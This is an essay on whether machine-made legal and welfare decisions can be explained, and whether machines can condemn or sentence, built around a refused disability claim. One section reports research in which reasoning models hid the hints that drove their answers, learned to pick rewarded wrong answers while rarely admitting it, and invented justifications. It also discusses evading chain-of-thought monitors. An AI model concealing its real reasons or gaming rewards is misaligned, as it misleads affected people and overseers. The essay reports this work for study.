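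The claim that explanations are necessary is easier to attack. Huq prefers audits, and if auditors caught every mistake, nobody would need to contest one. But auditors work largely from the office's own records, and a claimant may know something that the records omit. An audit also doesn't tell her whether to reapply next year, so she would still have an interest in an explanation that helps her plan, even if the system never made a mistake.

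The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If the office refuses the woman because she can walk 200 metres, it implies that being able to walk 200 metres counts against anybody who claims the same benefit. To treat a later claimant differently, it has to point to a relevant difference between them. Other claimants can therefore use the woman's letter to show that the office is inconsistent. Because reasons commit people in this way, it can be sensible not to give one. A judge may be sure who should win a case but unsure of the principle, and may not want to settle later cases unintentionally.

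### Decisions without reasons

In England and the United States, a jury can convict someone of burglary without giving reasons, and few people think this alone makes the verdict illegitimate. Equality by Lot's *What is a Majority?* (2020), a blog post about citizen juries, argues that final decision-makers in general should not have to justify their decisions. On this view, a jury applies a community standard that is inscrutable to the advocates, who work with rules. That may describe what juries do, but it's a worrying model for government, because people would be judged by standards they couldn't understand, as Josef K. is in Kafka's *The Trial*.

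Lazar does not discuss juries, but his view that officials may explain a system instead of each decision suggests a reply. The public can learn how courts select jurors, hear most of the evidence in open court, and hear the judge explain the law. The defendant knows the charge, and the judge who sentences him gives reasons for the sentence. So citizens can learn most of what Lazar wants them to know, although the jurors explain nothing. But nobody can tell whether the jurors followed the judge's directions or convicted the defendant because of his accent, so juries remain at least a partial exception to the duty to give reasons.

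Juries that give no reasons for their verdicts are a poor precedent for a machine that gives none for its decisions. A jury decides one case and disbands, so it has no later cases in which to be consistent. A system that decides thousands of benefit claims will have later cases, and the public has good reason to want to know how it will decide them.

Some critics object that human explanations are no better than silence, because people rationalise their decisions afterwards and may not know their own motives. Lazar thinks this is too gloomy about human reasoning. He also replies that an institution can explain its decisions without looking into anyone's mind, by showing what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave, whether it treated like cases alike, and whether the right people decided. Such explanations are good at exposing officials who ignore evidence or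 exceed their powers, but less good at exposing a prejudiced officer who follows every step and cites the correct rule. Only a comparison of many decisions is likely to reveal her prejudice. American discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, uses such comparisons, requiring an employer to justify its practice when there are suspicious statistical patterns in its hiring.

### When accuracy matters more

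Many people conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since most patients will want the medical treatment that works better even if nobody knows why it does. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would justify rule by a wise and benign dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow just because he is a dictator. His reply shows that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, but not how many more wrong decisions we should accept in order to get explanations. Lazar himself accepts that an important enough end can justify power that fails his other standards.

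Lazar is more convincing about why medicine is special. Clinical trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. These conditions are often missing when officials use software to govern. His example is bail, where nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg's comparison of lenient and strict judges suggests that some checking is possible even there.

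His conditions also lead to different conclusions about different decisions within a single welfare office. Claimants could accept not knowing how a tool calculates their income, because they can check the result against a payslip, but they would need to know how it judges the severity of an illness. A ministry that wants to cut spending also has different aims from the claimant. The case for explanation is therefore strongest where the office's accuracy figures are hardest to verify.

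Secrecy can also make a system work better. If a search engine published its method, businesses could easily manipulate their rankings. Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, but says that officials can still explain secret systems to the public's representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI to a parliamentary committee in private. This may be the best arrangement for detecting benefit fraud, but it gives no explanation to a claimant whom the system wrongly accuses.

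### Whether publishing the rule is enough

A government might publish the rule it applies and leave people to work out how it affected their own cases. Knowing the rule helped people in Australia, where a system known as Robodebt compared people's incomes with the benefits they had received and issued notices of debt. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months without work, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe money. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without detailed information about their own cases.

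Publishing the rule would have helped less in Indiana, which ran a pilot programme to automate decisions about who qualified for welfare. Some claimants received notices refusing them for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker and learned which document or signature was missing, but under the new system they had nobody to call. Knowing that claimants must cooperate would not have told them what they had failed to do. Publishing a rule exposes faults in the rule, but claimants also need information about their own files to find faults there.

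In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes a compromise for cases where nobody can feasibly explain each decision. The institution would publish stable principles on what its system should and should not do, send short, plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and let people ask for reconsideration. This is sensible, but Abiri is concerned with perceived legitimacy, and he relies on research showing that people accept bad news more readily when an authority explains it clearly. A soothing but false letter might serve that purpose just as well, yet be useless to someone trying to find the mistake in her file.

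### The refused claim

Suppose the woman gets a letter saying only that her claim for disability benefit has failed. She can appeal, but she has to guess what to argue. Suppose instead the letter says that she can walk 200 metres and that the rule excludes anyone who can walk more than 50. She may know that she managed 200 metres only on a good day, with four rests, or that the figure belongs to another claimant. She can argue that the legal test is whether she can walk such a distance repeatedly, and point out that the office has ignored her difficulty in concentrating. If the office is right on every point, she can avoid a hopeless appeal, reapply if she gets worse, or ask her member of parliament to have the rule changed.

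How much the letter helps depends on what the woman can do next. Vredenburgh notes that an explanation cannot overturn a refusal where there is no appeals process, and that an appeals process does little for people who don't know whether they should use it. She also needs the letter to be true. But nothing on the list requires a person to have written the letter. She could find the wrong figure just as easily in a letter from a machine, and the office that sent it could be held to the same rule in the next case.

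Lazar says that automated systems could in principle meet the same demands for explanation as human institutions. Vredenburgh would let AI systems serve as the free experts who explain some decisions, but would keep human experts for people who have to appeal. Both accounts limit the use of opaque systems, but neither makes being human a requirement for giving reasons.

In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority to bind the parties depends on a justification specific to the case, which a human judge has written and can defend. De Oliveira excludes machines on the ground that statistical systems, however accurate, produce correlations and not reasons about the case. That may rule out risk scores, but to rule out language models De Oliveira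 needs a further argument, either that the text they write doesn't count as the reason for a criminal sentence or that reasons bind people only when a human takes responsibility for them.

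## Whether a machine-generated explanation counts as giving reasons

Suppose the welfare office uses software to score disability claims and pays those that get at least 60 points. The average claim gets 65, and the woman's gets 47. The office could explain the refusal in three ways.

It could send her a list of weighted factors, showing that her walking distance lowered her score by 9 points, the lack of recent hospital treatment by 6, and her postcode by 3. She might spot that the distance is wrong, or object that her postcode should not count at all. But the list contains no rule, so she can't tell why hospital treatment matters or what argument would win an appeal. With a complex system, the list may also be an estimate. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe a well-known technique, LIME, which changes the inputs slightly, observes how the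 output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Such techniques can produce plausible but contradictory explanations of the same system.

Alternatively, the office could have a language model write a letter from the file and the result. The letter might cite the 50-metre limit and the finding that she can walk 200 metres, and she could dispute either. But if the score came before the letter, a neighbour who also walks 200 metres might get the benefit, and she could win the argument about distance and still be 3 points worse off because of her postcode.

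Finally, the office could give her an aligned explanation, a stated justification that matches how the office actually reached its decision. The wording might be identical to the language model's letter, but here the rule and the distance really did decide her claim, so correcting the distance to 40 metres would change the result and changing her postcode would not. Cox points out that people who ask "why?" usually want to know both what produced the decision and what justifies it, in enough detail to check that the two match.

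A human officer could send any of these letters. For example, an officer who refuses every tenth claim to meet a target and then cites the medical facts is sending the unaligned letter. Anyone who argues that only humans can give reasons has to show that a machine could never send the aligned letter.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, tries to show this with two imaginary creatures. The Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, lives in a universe governed entirely by physics and knows where every particle is, so it can work out exactly what ink marks a judge's printer would produce. The syntax monster lives in a universe where patterns in existing texts determine every future text, and it uses those patterns to work out the same judgment word for word. People in both universes then replace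 their judges with these creatures.

Suppose each creature rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If they answered truthfully, the Martian would describe the positions of particles, and the monster would describe how often certain strings of characters occur in certain texts. Neither answer tries to tell Tom why he *should* pay. Both lack what Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls a normative rationale, a basis for the decision that at least aims to justify it. The printed judgment will contain good legal reasons, because a human judge would have written the same words, but he argues that the creature did not decide on the basis of those reasons.

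He does not think this matters for every job. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist relies on causes and correlations too. He holds judges to a different standard, but a very low one. An official who mechanically applies a rule meets it, because a rule is the kind of thing that can justify a decision. His argument also doesn't require machines to be unconscious or to lack understanding, since the monster could understand every word it prints and still have the wrong kind of basis for its ruling.

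The argument therefore depends on whether real AI systems resemble the monster. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says they all do and always will, because every system uses correlations with past events to predict what humans would consider correct. He dismisses any other kind of system as science fiction.

That is too sweeping. A simple program that refuses anyone whose recorded walking distance exceeds 50 metres meets his own standard, because it applies a rule. Yet he uses his argument to condemn existing automated payment orders, and some of the software behind them may do little more than apply rules.

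The way engineers train a system on data does not settle how it reaches its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small network trained only on examples of clock-face arithmetic and found that it had learned a general method of addition based on trigonometry. Some systems also learn without predicting human opinion. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. These examples don't show that a language model applies the statute when it refuses a disability claim, and we would have to examine the model to find out.

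A common objection to Ebrahimi Afrouzi is that a judge's decision also comes from neurons, which have nothing to do with reasons. He replies that this compares the wrong levels. Neurons correspond to the currents in a computer's circuits, while a statistical algorithm emerges from those currents much as reasoning emerges from neurons. He adds that reasoning, according to most philosophers, does not reduce to neurons, whereas an algorithm does reduce to circuits.

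A defender of machine judges might say that neither half of this convincingly rules out machine reasoning, and the defender would have a point. Different chips can run the same program, and philosophers often use facts like this to argue that thoughts do not reduce to neurons. If a higher-level description of a brain can reveal reasons, we also need to know why a higher-level description of a network could not. Ebrahimi Afrouzi locates human reasons in conscious reasoning, which might explain the difference, but he says his argument does not depend on consciousness.

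His argument also allows machines to do a lot. He admits that juries are a serious problem for it, since they don't explain their verdicts. He considers the solution that only questions of law need a normative rationale, in which case a machine could perhaps serve as a juror. Many disability claims depend largely on facts, such as how far the woman can walk and how often. If he adopts this solution, he has no objection to a machine deciding those facts while a human decides whether they meet the legal threshold.

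### Acting for the right reasons

There is a similar argument against autonomous weapons, but it concerns the motives of whoever acts. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defend the common moral aversion to such weapons with two objections. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules for a machine to follow. The second is that someone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, and a machine cannot act for reasons at all. This second objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

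In one thought experiment, a racist joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but he kills only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even though he does what a good soldier would do. Unlike the racist, however, a machine does not act for a terrible reason, because it has no reasons. A closer comparison is the sociopathic soldier in a related example, who follows the rules without being moved by moral considerations. If the killings are justified, it is clearer that something is wrong with him than that he wrongs the people he kills.

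The same doubt arises in court when a judge who despises burglars gives one of them exactly the three years that the law requires. The burglar might reasonably worry that the judge's contempt affected the sentence. If it didn't, the judge still has a bad character, but it is harder to say what is wrong with the sentence. Motives also matter for later cases, because a judge who follows the law only when it agrees with his prejudices will stop following it when it doesn't. To predict later decisions, people need an aligned explanation, and it is an open question whether a machine needs motives to provide one.

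### Judging the opinion instead of the process

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that we should judge a machine by its opinions, not by how it produces them. He proposes having a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts then evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the program does at least as well as the average human, Volokh considers it good enough for the job. For a supreme court, the comparison would be with the average candidate for that court.

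The panel judges by persuasiveness, at least on questions of law. Volokh would have the machine write the best argument for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. If the argument persuades the experts, he says, they have concluded that the result is correct. He thinks a credible AI judge must explain its rulings, but in a passage that Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes, he is careful to ask only for reasons that support the result, not for an account of why the machine reached it.

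Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that an onlooker could also write a good justification for the Martian's ruling without changing what the ruling was based on. In many hard cases, several results are defensible, and part of what makes one right is that it came from a process we had good reason to adopt. He argues that weighing reasons is such a process, unlike consulting correlations. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only the text of the justification matters, but it doesn't settle which processes are acceptable, because a legislature might defend a machine in advance as fast, consistent and easy to correct.

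A more practical flaw in the contest is that each opinion can be persuasive while the set of opinions is inconsistent. A panel that reads the woman's letter will find it persuasive, because the rule and the walking distance support the refusal. The panel can't see that she lost 3 points for her postcode, or that her neighbour won. Volokh could fix this by giving the panel pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, but he would then be testing what determines the decisions as well as how persuasive the opinions are.

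Courts sometimes examine how an official reached a decision as well as the written reasons for it. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the Australian case Tickner v Chapman, in which a minister had to consider representations about a proposed development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but relied on a summary. The judges held that the statute required him to personally consider what the representations said, so a well-written decision could not make up for his failure to do so.

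Pasquale concludes that a human should think through the reasons in most official decisions. He criticizes a plan in Nevada to have a language model draft rulings on unemployment benefits, intended to cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. But Tickner concerned a duty that a statute gave to a particular minister, and summaries are a problem because they may omit something important, whereas a machine can read every page. Pasquale would answer that the machine only predicts what someone who had considered the pages would write. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes the same claim about AI, and Pasquale's version needs the same evidence.

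### Whether honest judges give aligned explanations

Cox claims that even an honest judge who knows exactly why she decided a case will often give an unaligned explanation. The cause is normative uncertainty, which remains even when all the facts are known. This claim is more surprising than the common objection that human judges hide their prejudices or don't know their own minds.

In Cox's example, an empty self-driving car is heading for a crowd at a junction. A bystander, Turner, hacks into it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. Turner argues that she acted out of public necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to prevent a public disaster. The judge is 50% confident in each of two theories of what he should do. One is that the defence fails when the defendant uses somebody as a mere means to save others, and the other is that it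 always succeeds. Under both theories, the case is easy and a mistake would be serious, so he has no reason to prefer either result, and Cox thinks he may rationally toss a coin.

Suppose the coin favours Turner. The judge can write an ordinary opinion or one that admits to the coin toss:

| Ruling | If the defence fails | If the defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Primo wins, for legal reasons | Right | Obviously wrong |
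| Turner wins, for legal reasons | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the opinion admits the coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

Each ordinary opinion has a 50% chance of being right, but the candid one, which mentions the coin, has no chance, because both theories say that the law clearly settles the case and that a coin does not. A judge who wants to do what he ought will therefore leave the coin out, and his opinion will not match how he decided. Cox argues that the same is true when judges are more confident in one theory than another, or when they break the tie more respectably, such as by asking which party can better afford to lose.

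Cox's example depends on both theories condemning candour. A judge who gave some weight to a theory that values openness might have reason to mention his doubts, and Cox accepts that judges sometimes do. The judge's explanation also departs less from his actual reasoning than the woman's letter does from how her claim was decided. He seriously considered the legal reason he gives, thinks it has an even chance of being right, and may have to follow it as a precedent in later cases. The reason in the letter may have had nothing to do with the result, and the postcode that did affect it will go on affecting other claims. Cox shows that giving aligned explanations does not separate all good judges from all machines, but not that judges and machines fall short by the same amount.

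### Whether to demand more from machines

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by John Zerilli and three co-authors (2019), argues that if human explanations are also unreliable, it may be unfair to demand more from machines. When we ask an official to explain a decision, we want her reasons in everyday terms, such as what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, not a description of her brain. The paper argues that the same kind of explanation should normally be enough for an algorithm.

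Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings and never mentioned the pair's position.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard on which some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are at least two good reasons to agree. We know from experience how people go wrong, and to suspect a tired officer or one with a target to meet, but a machine may rely on a pattern nobody would think to ask about. One system may also decide every claim in the country, so a single hidden fault can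 do far more damage than one prejudiced officer.

The information is also easier to get from a machine. The office can run the woman's claim again with a different postcode and see whether the score changes, but it can't make an officer forget the file and decide again. So machine decisions could be better explained than human ones, provided the office does these tests and doesn't simply ask the machine to explain its answer.

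### Whether models report what drives their answers

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so that reasoning may be the real basis for the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

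On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where choosing a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose the rewarded answer almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing this in less than 2% of cases, and sometimes they made up an argument for the wrong answer. A benefits system that behaved like this could be influenced by a stray comment in the woman's file and still write a sensible letter that mentioned only her walking distance.

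These models are old by 2026 standards, and a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to do without written steps. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a long calculation of arrears than to a quick judgment that an illness is not severe enough, even though the woman most needs to know the real reason for that judgment.

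In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that a model's written reasoning alone is not a trustworthy explanation of how it reached its answer. They recommend checking that reasoning against other evidence, including experiments on the model's internal workings. The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

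Some influences on decisions can be detected only by comparing many answers. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 legal questions, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people estimated what was reasonable and the others what was ideal. The models, which were told to give a number and no reasoning, mostly answered within the range of the human answers, so they came fairly close to human judgment without stating reasons. But their answers varied less than people's and tended to favour governments and companies more. The researchers call these findings preliminary. If benefits software had a similar tendency, each refusal letter could cite a real rule and a true fact, and no claimant could detect the bias from her own letter.

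### What EU law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position "a genuine right to an explanation", whose main purpose, as Metikoš and van Domselaar report, is to let them contest the decision.

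The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data the system used and how. A company may be able to meet this requirement by telling the person how different data would have changed the result, but not by supplying only a complicated formula. If the company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

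The words "actually applied" count against a letter that a language model writes after the score is settled, however persuasive it is. A clear and accurate version of the weighted list might pass, especially if it included the score the woman would have got with a corrected walking distance. But the list would still describe the decision without justifying it. If the office admitted that her postcode lowered her score by 3 points, the admission might satisfy the right to an explanation and give her a strong reason to appeal.

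This right covers only solely automated decisions, so an office might avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers certain systems that assist a human, and entitles people to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that neither law clearly settles whether an explanation must be faithful to the system's workings or merely plausible. They discuss the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's proposal to use models simple enough to inspect directly, which she argues can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones. For a disability claim, such a model might be a short table of points. Language models depend on large, opaque networks, so a strict requirement to use inspectable models could exclude them from legal proceedings.

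## Standing to blame and punish

Standing to blame is the right to condemn someone's conduct, and a person can lack it even when the conduct was wrong. On one view, a machine could explain a burglar's three-year sentence completely and truthfully and still lack the standing to pass it. Most of the case against AI judges rests instead on what machines do badly. Paar (2026), for example, argues that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify its rulings. An objection about standing would apply even to an AI that had all three.

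### How people lose the standing to blame

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G.A. Cohen asks who is entitled to condemn terrorists. He argues that people who face criticism can deny the act, or justify or excuse it. They can also challenge the critic's right to condemn them. Todd quotes this argument at length in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019).

One challenge to a critic's standing is "Look who's talking". If Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed an evening at their club, Goldstein can point out that Shapiro missed two the week before. Another is "You're involved in it yourself". A Nazi officer cannot condemn a soldier for obeying his order, even if the soldier should have refused and accepted death. Other people can still condemn the soldier, so the officer's complicity is no excuse for obeying.

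People also tell critics to mind their own business. In one of Todd's examples, Ian keeps interrupting his partner, and it may not be a friend's place to say anything. A friend who treats his own partner the same way isn't entitled even to feel indignant in private. Todd reserves the term "moral standing" for the entitlement to feel indignant.

Todd also thinks that complicity matters only as evidence that someone isn't committed to the relevant values. He imagines Jonas, a Nazi commander who secretly opposes the regime. Jonas has to order somebody to watch the fence of a death camp, and he picks the soldier most likely to let prisoners escape. But the soldier raises the alarm, and the guards kill the prisoners. Jonas gave the order, yet he seems entitled to condemn the soldier because, unlike an ordinary Nazi commander, he is committed to the values the soldier violated. Todd concludes that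 people have standing if and only if they have this commitment, which means at least endorsing the values and having some motivation to act on them.

A clean record is not enough to give someone standing to blame. A shopkeeper who would happily shoplift but has no car to reach other shops has no more right to be outraged at a thief than an actual shoplifter does. A bad record also doesn't disqualify someone forever. A man who abandoned his family at 25 but has truly reformed by 45 may blame a young man who does the same.

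The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, whom Todd quotes and criticises, explains hypocrisy differently. He argues that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct. A hypocrite doesn't do this, and so protects himself from the disapproval he inflicts on somebody else, as if his own interests counted for more. Todd objects that people can even be hypocritical about a character in a film, who has no interests to neglect. That objection has little force in court, where the blame is public and the defendant is a real person with interests.

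### Punishment as condemnation

In 1965, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment is a conventional way of expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval, which distinguishes it from a mere penalty, such as a parking fine. By condemning a burglar, a state can disown the burglary on its citizens' behalf and avoid appearing to condone it. Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, puts more weight on the victim, whose self-respect may depend on other people recognising that her rights count. A community shows this recognition partly by condemning those who violate her rights.

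The legal philosopher Antony Duff argues that a criminal trial both establishes facts about the defendant and calls him, as a citizen, to answer to his fellow citizens for a wrong that concerns them all. He can deny the charge, offer a defence or admit his guilt, and if he has no good answer, they condemn him through the verdict. The complaint about minding your own business therefore applies to courts as well as individuals, since a man who burgles a house in Leeds owes no such answer to a court in Lima. Duff adds that those who call a defendant to account must be prepared to answer for how they have treated him.

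Put together, these ideas give an argument against machine sentencing:

1. A criminal sentence condemns the offender as well as taking away his money or liberty.
2. Condemnation needs a condemner with standing.
3. A machine has no standing.
4. So a burglar whom a machine sentences to three years suffers harsh treatment, but nobody condemns him.

A hypocrite who condemns a thief still condemns him, although he has no standing to do so. So even if a machine lacks standing, it may not follow that its sentence is only harsh treatment. To reach that conclusion, a defender of the argument has to show either that a machine cannot condemn at all or that its condemnation would not count as the community's.

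The conclusion also doesn't establish that the sentence is illegitimate. States sometimes confine people without condemning them, as when they quarantine the sick. The philosopher David Boonin has argued that if condemnation is the aim, a public statement could achieve it without prison. Taylor can accept this, because he doesn't use condemnation to justify punishment. He claims only that if something else justifies punishment, such as a reduction in crime, the condemnation that accompanies sentencing is still worth having. This premise is easy to accept, but it weakens the result, since a machine that sentenced people more fairly might make up for the lost condemnation. An argument about legitimacy needs the stronger claim that a state may imprison a burglar for his crime only if it also condemns him for it.

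Some philosophers would not regard the absence of condemnation as a loss. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reviews theories on which blame is a way to demand respect from a wrongdoer, protest his conduct or bring him to share his victim's understanding of it. She concludes that our practices of blame are fundamentally flawed, that research has confirmed their harms, and that their real benefits do not depend on excluding AI. If she is right, a court that detained dangerous people without condemning them might be an improvement. But many victims want more than safety, and a court that treated crime only as a danger to contain would have little to offer them.

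### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

Taylor tests the value of condemnation with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs every case herself, while Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program called ProTRACTOR without exercising his own judgement. The program is exactly as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence, so any objection to Joe has to concern how he reaches his sentences. Taylor admits that few real judges behave like Joe, although people's tendency to trust computers too much may bring some of them close.

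The objection depends on a distinction Taylor takes from the philosopher Gary Watson between two kinds of responsibility. People are accountable for an outcome if others can properly praise or blame them for it, while an act is attributable to them if it is truly theirs, so that they are its author. If Joe knowingly relied on a bad program, we could blame him for the unjust sentences that followed, but he still would not be their author. If ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance, and Joe did not share it, its biased sentences would not reflect his values.

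We can properly ask Joe why he relies on ProTRACTOR. It makes no sense to ask him why this burglar should get three years when the last one got two, because he has never considered the question. Joe is therefore not answerable for the sentence, meaning that he can't properly be asked to justify it as his own. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) defends a single account of responsibility against David Shoemaker's division of it into three kinds. Joe's position looks much the same on either view, since the only decision he can defend is his decision to delegate.

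Taylor infers that Joe does not condemn anyone. When Judy gives one burglar a longer sentence than another, she expresses the opinion that his crime was worse, but Joe has no such opinion to express.

This goes too far. Taylor's example shows that Joe fails to express *how* wrong each crime was, which is a smaller failure than not condemning it. In England, a judge must impose a life sentence for murder whatever she thinks of the case, and nobody supposes that the murderer escapes condemnation as a result. Joe also knows what the burglar did and may think it was despicable, but he cannot mean anything by the difference between a sentence of two years and one of three.

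### From judicial control to public control

If Joe's problem is lack of control, one solution is to give control back to him. Taylor calls this meaningful judicial control, where judges treat the program's recommendation as one consideration and make up their own minds. He thinks this would preserve condemnation but doubts that courts can achieve it. A program as good as Judy may be too complex for judges to understand, COMPAS's workings are a trade secret, and judges who could overrule a program may not bother to.

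Taylor then considers whether people other than the judge could have control. In debates about autonomous weapons, many writers accept that a weapon's designers and regulators can share control of it with the commander who uses it. Similarly, people who program a sentencing system to treat domestic burglary more harshly than shoplifting might implicitly condemn burglary more severely. Under this principle of meaningful human control, the condemnation need not come from the judge.

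A programmer at a private company who disapproves of burglary does so only as a private person. The victim of a burglary needs to know that her community takes her rights seriously, and the programmer has no standing to speak for that community. Taylor therefore settles on meaningful public control, which requires that public agents control sentencing decisions. A public agent acts on behalf of the political community and in line with its values. Judges are the familiar example, but the staff of a public agency that designs a sentencing algorithm could also qualify.

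In Taylor's view, a company could also qualify if its contract specified the system so closely that the public effectively decided what the system did. Few existing products are likely to meet this condition. A hostile feature in The Nation (2026) describes AI justice as largely a closed-source product that businesspeople design for profit. Systems that learn from data pose a further problem, even for a public agency, because no programmer chooses the rules they follow. The agency would need techniques that reveal how the system reaches its recommendations before it could be responsible for them.

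The best-known argument for human control that appeals to condemnation does not establish that a human must sentence a burglar, because a public agency can condemn him through an algorithm if it designs the algorithm and understands it well enough.

It is doubtful whether Taylor can consistently allow this. Joe's sentences are not his own because he chose a general policy and never considered the individual case. But the agency's staff never considered this burglar's case either, since they decided in advance how much planning, damage and remorse should count. Taylor could reply that they chose these standards, while Joe took ProTRACTOR's on trust. But then Joe could condemn people if he studied the program once, agreed with its standards, and followed it for the rest of his career.

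A defender of the argument has to decide whether it is enough for people to write or endorse the standards. If it is, the burglar has no right to have a person decide his sentence. If someone has to judge his particular crime, Taylor's public agency lacks standing, as Joe does. Duff's account of the trial favours requiring a person to judge the crime, because someone has to listen to the burglar's answer and assess it.

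### Whether a machine could condemn in its own right

Standing to blame a burglar depends on commitment to the values that the burglar violated. A clean record is not enough, since Todd's shopkeeper without a car has one too. A machine has never stolen anything or driven drunk, so nobody can accuse it of hypocrisy, as they might accuse a judge. But if it has no values, it lacks that commitment and deserves no credit for its innocence.

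Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that machines have no values of their own. She thinks algorithms act in some ways like philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. A zombie may step off your foot when you say it hurts, but if it has never felt pain, it is unclear whether your pain was its reason. She holds that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and that without this capacity, "values" are just items on a list with numerical weights.

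For the same reason, Véliz thinks people cannot really punish a machine. They could lock a robot in a cell, but this would be "mere staging", since the robot does not value its freedom. Her question is whether algorithms can be responsible, but Wallace's account of blame connects it to whether they may condemn others. He thinks people who blame someone owe it to that person to give up their own protection from blame for similar wrongs. A machine that nobody can meaningfully blame has no such protection to give up. If condemnation requires that each party can hold the other to account, a machine cannot take part in it.

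Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She says that we can only reprogram an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Language models now change their answers when a user gives them a good argument, although philosophers can still dispute whether they respond to it *as* a reason. In *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, Barrow (2022) points out that nobody can check from outside whether something is sentient. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who claim that machines can feel, because we cannot prove that rocks are not sentient either. Barrow finds the comparison weak, since rocks do not make decisions about people.

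Condemnation may not require feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J.J.C. Smart's and Watson's theories of blame allow a person to blame someone without emotion, by judging their conduct or character. A judge who has sentenced many burglars may feel only tired when she sentences another.

A psychopathic judge is a harder case for Véliz. She cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency, because they feel no remorse or sympathy and so cannot appreciate morality. But if the burglar learned years later that his judge had been a psychopath, he would hardly conclude that the court had never condemned him. The judge spoke for a community whose other members did care about burglary. An official's inner life therefore seems to matter less than whom the official speaks for.

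This supports the case for the machine, but the machine's position still differs from the psychopathic judge's. The psychopath is a citizen who lives under the law he applies and can go to prison for taking a bribe. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges ask whether it makes sense to extend blame to AI. If it does, this difference between the machine and the psychopath will shrink. If it doesn't, someone who thinks that condemners must themselves be open to blame has a reason to exclude machines, however well they reason.

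### States that have lost their standing

Human judges may lack standing too. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that when a state is complicit in the crimes it punishes, or commits similar wrongs, its officials may have no right to condemn them. He suspects this is true of the United States. As Taylor reports, Shelby thinks the authorities there would do better to punish only in order to contain violent crime, without claiming moral superiority.

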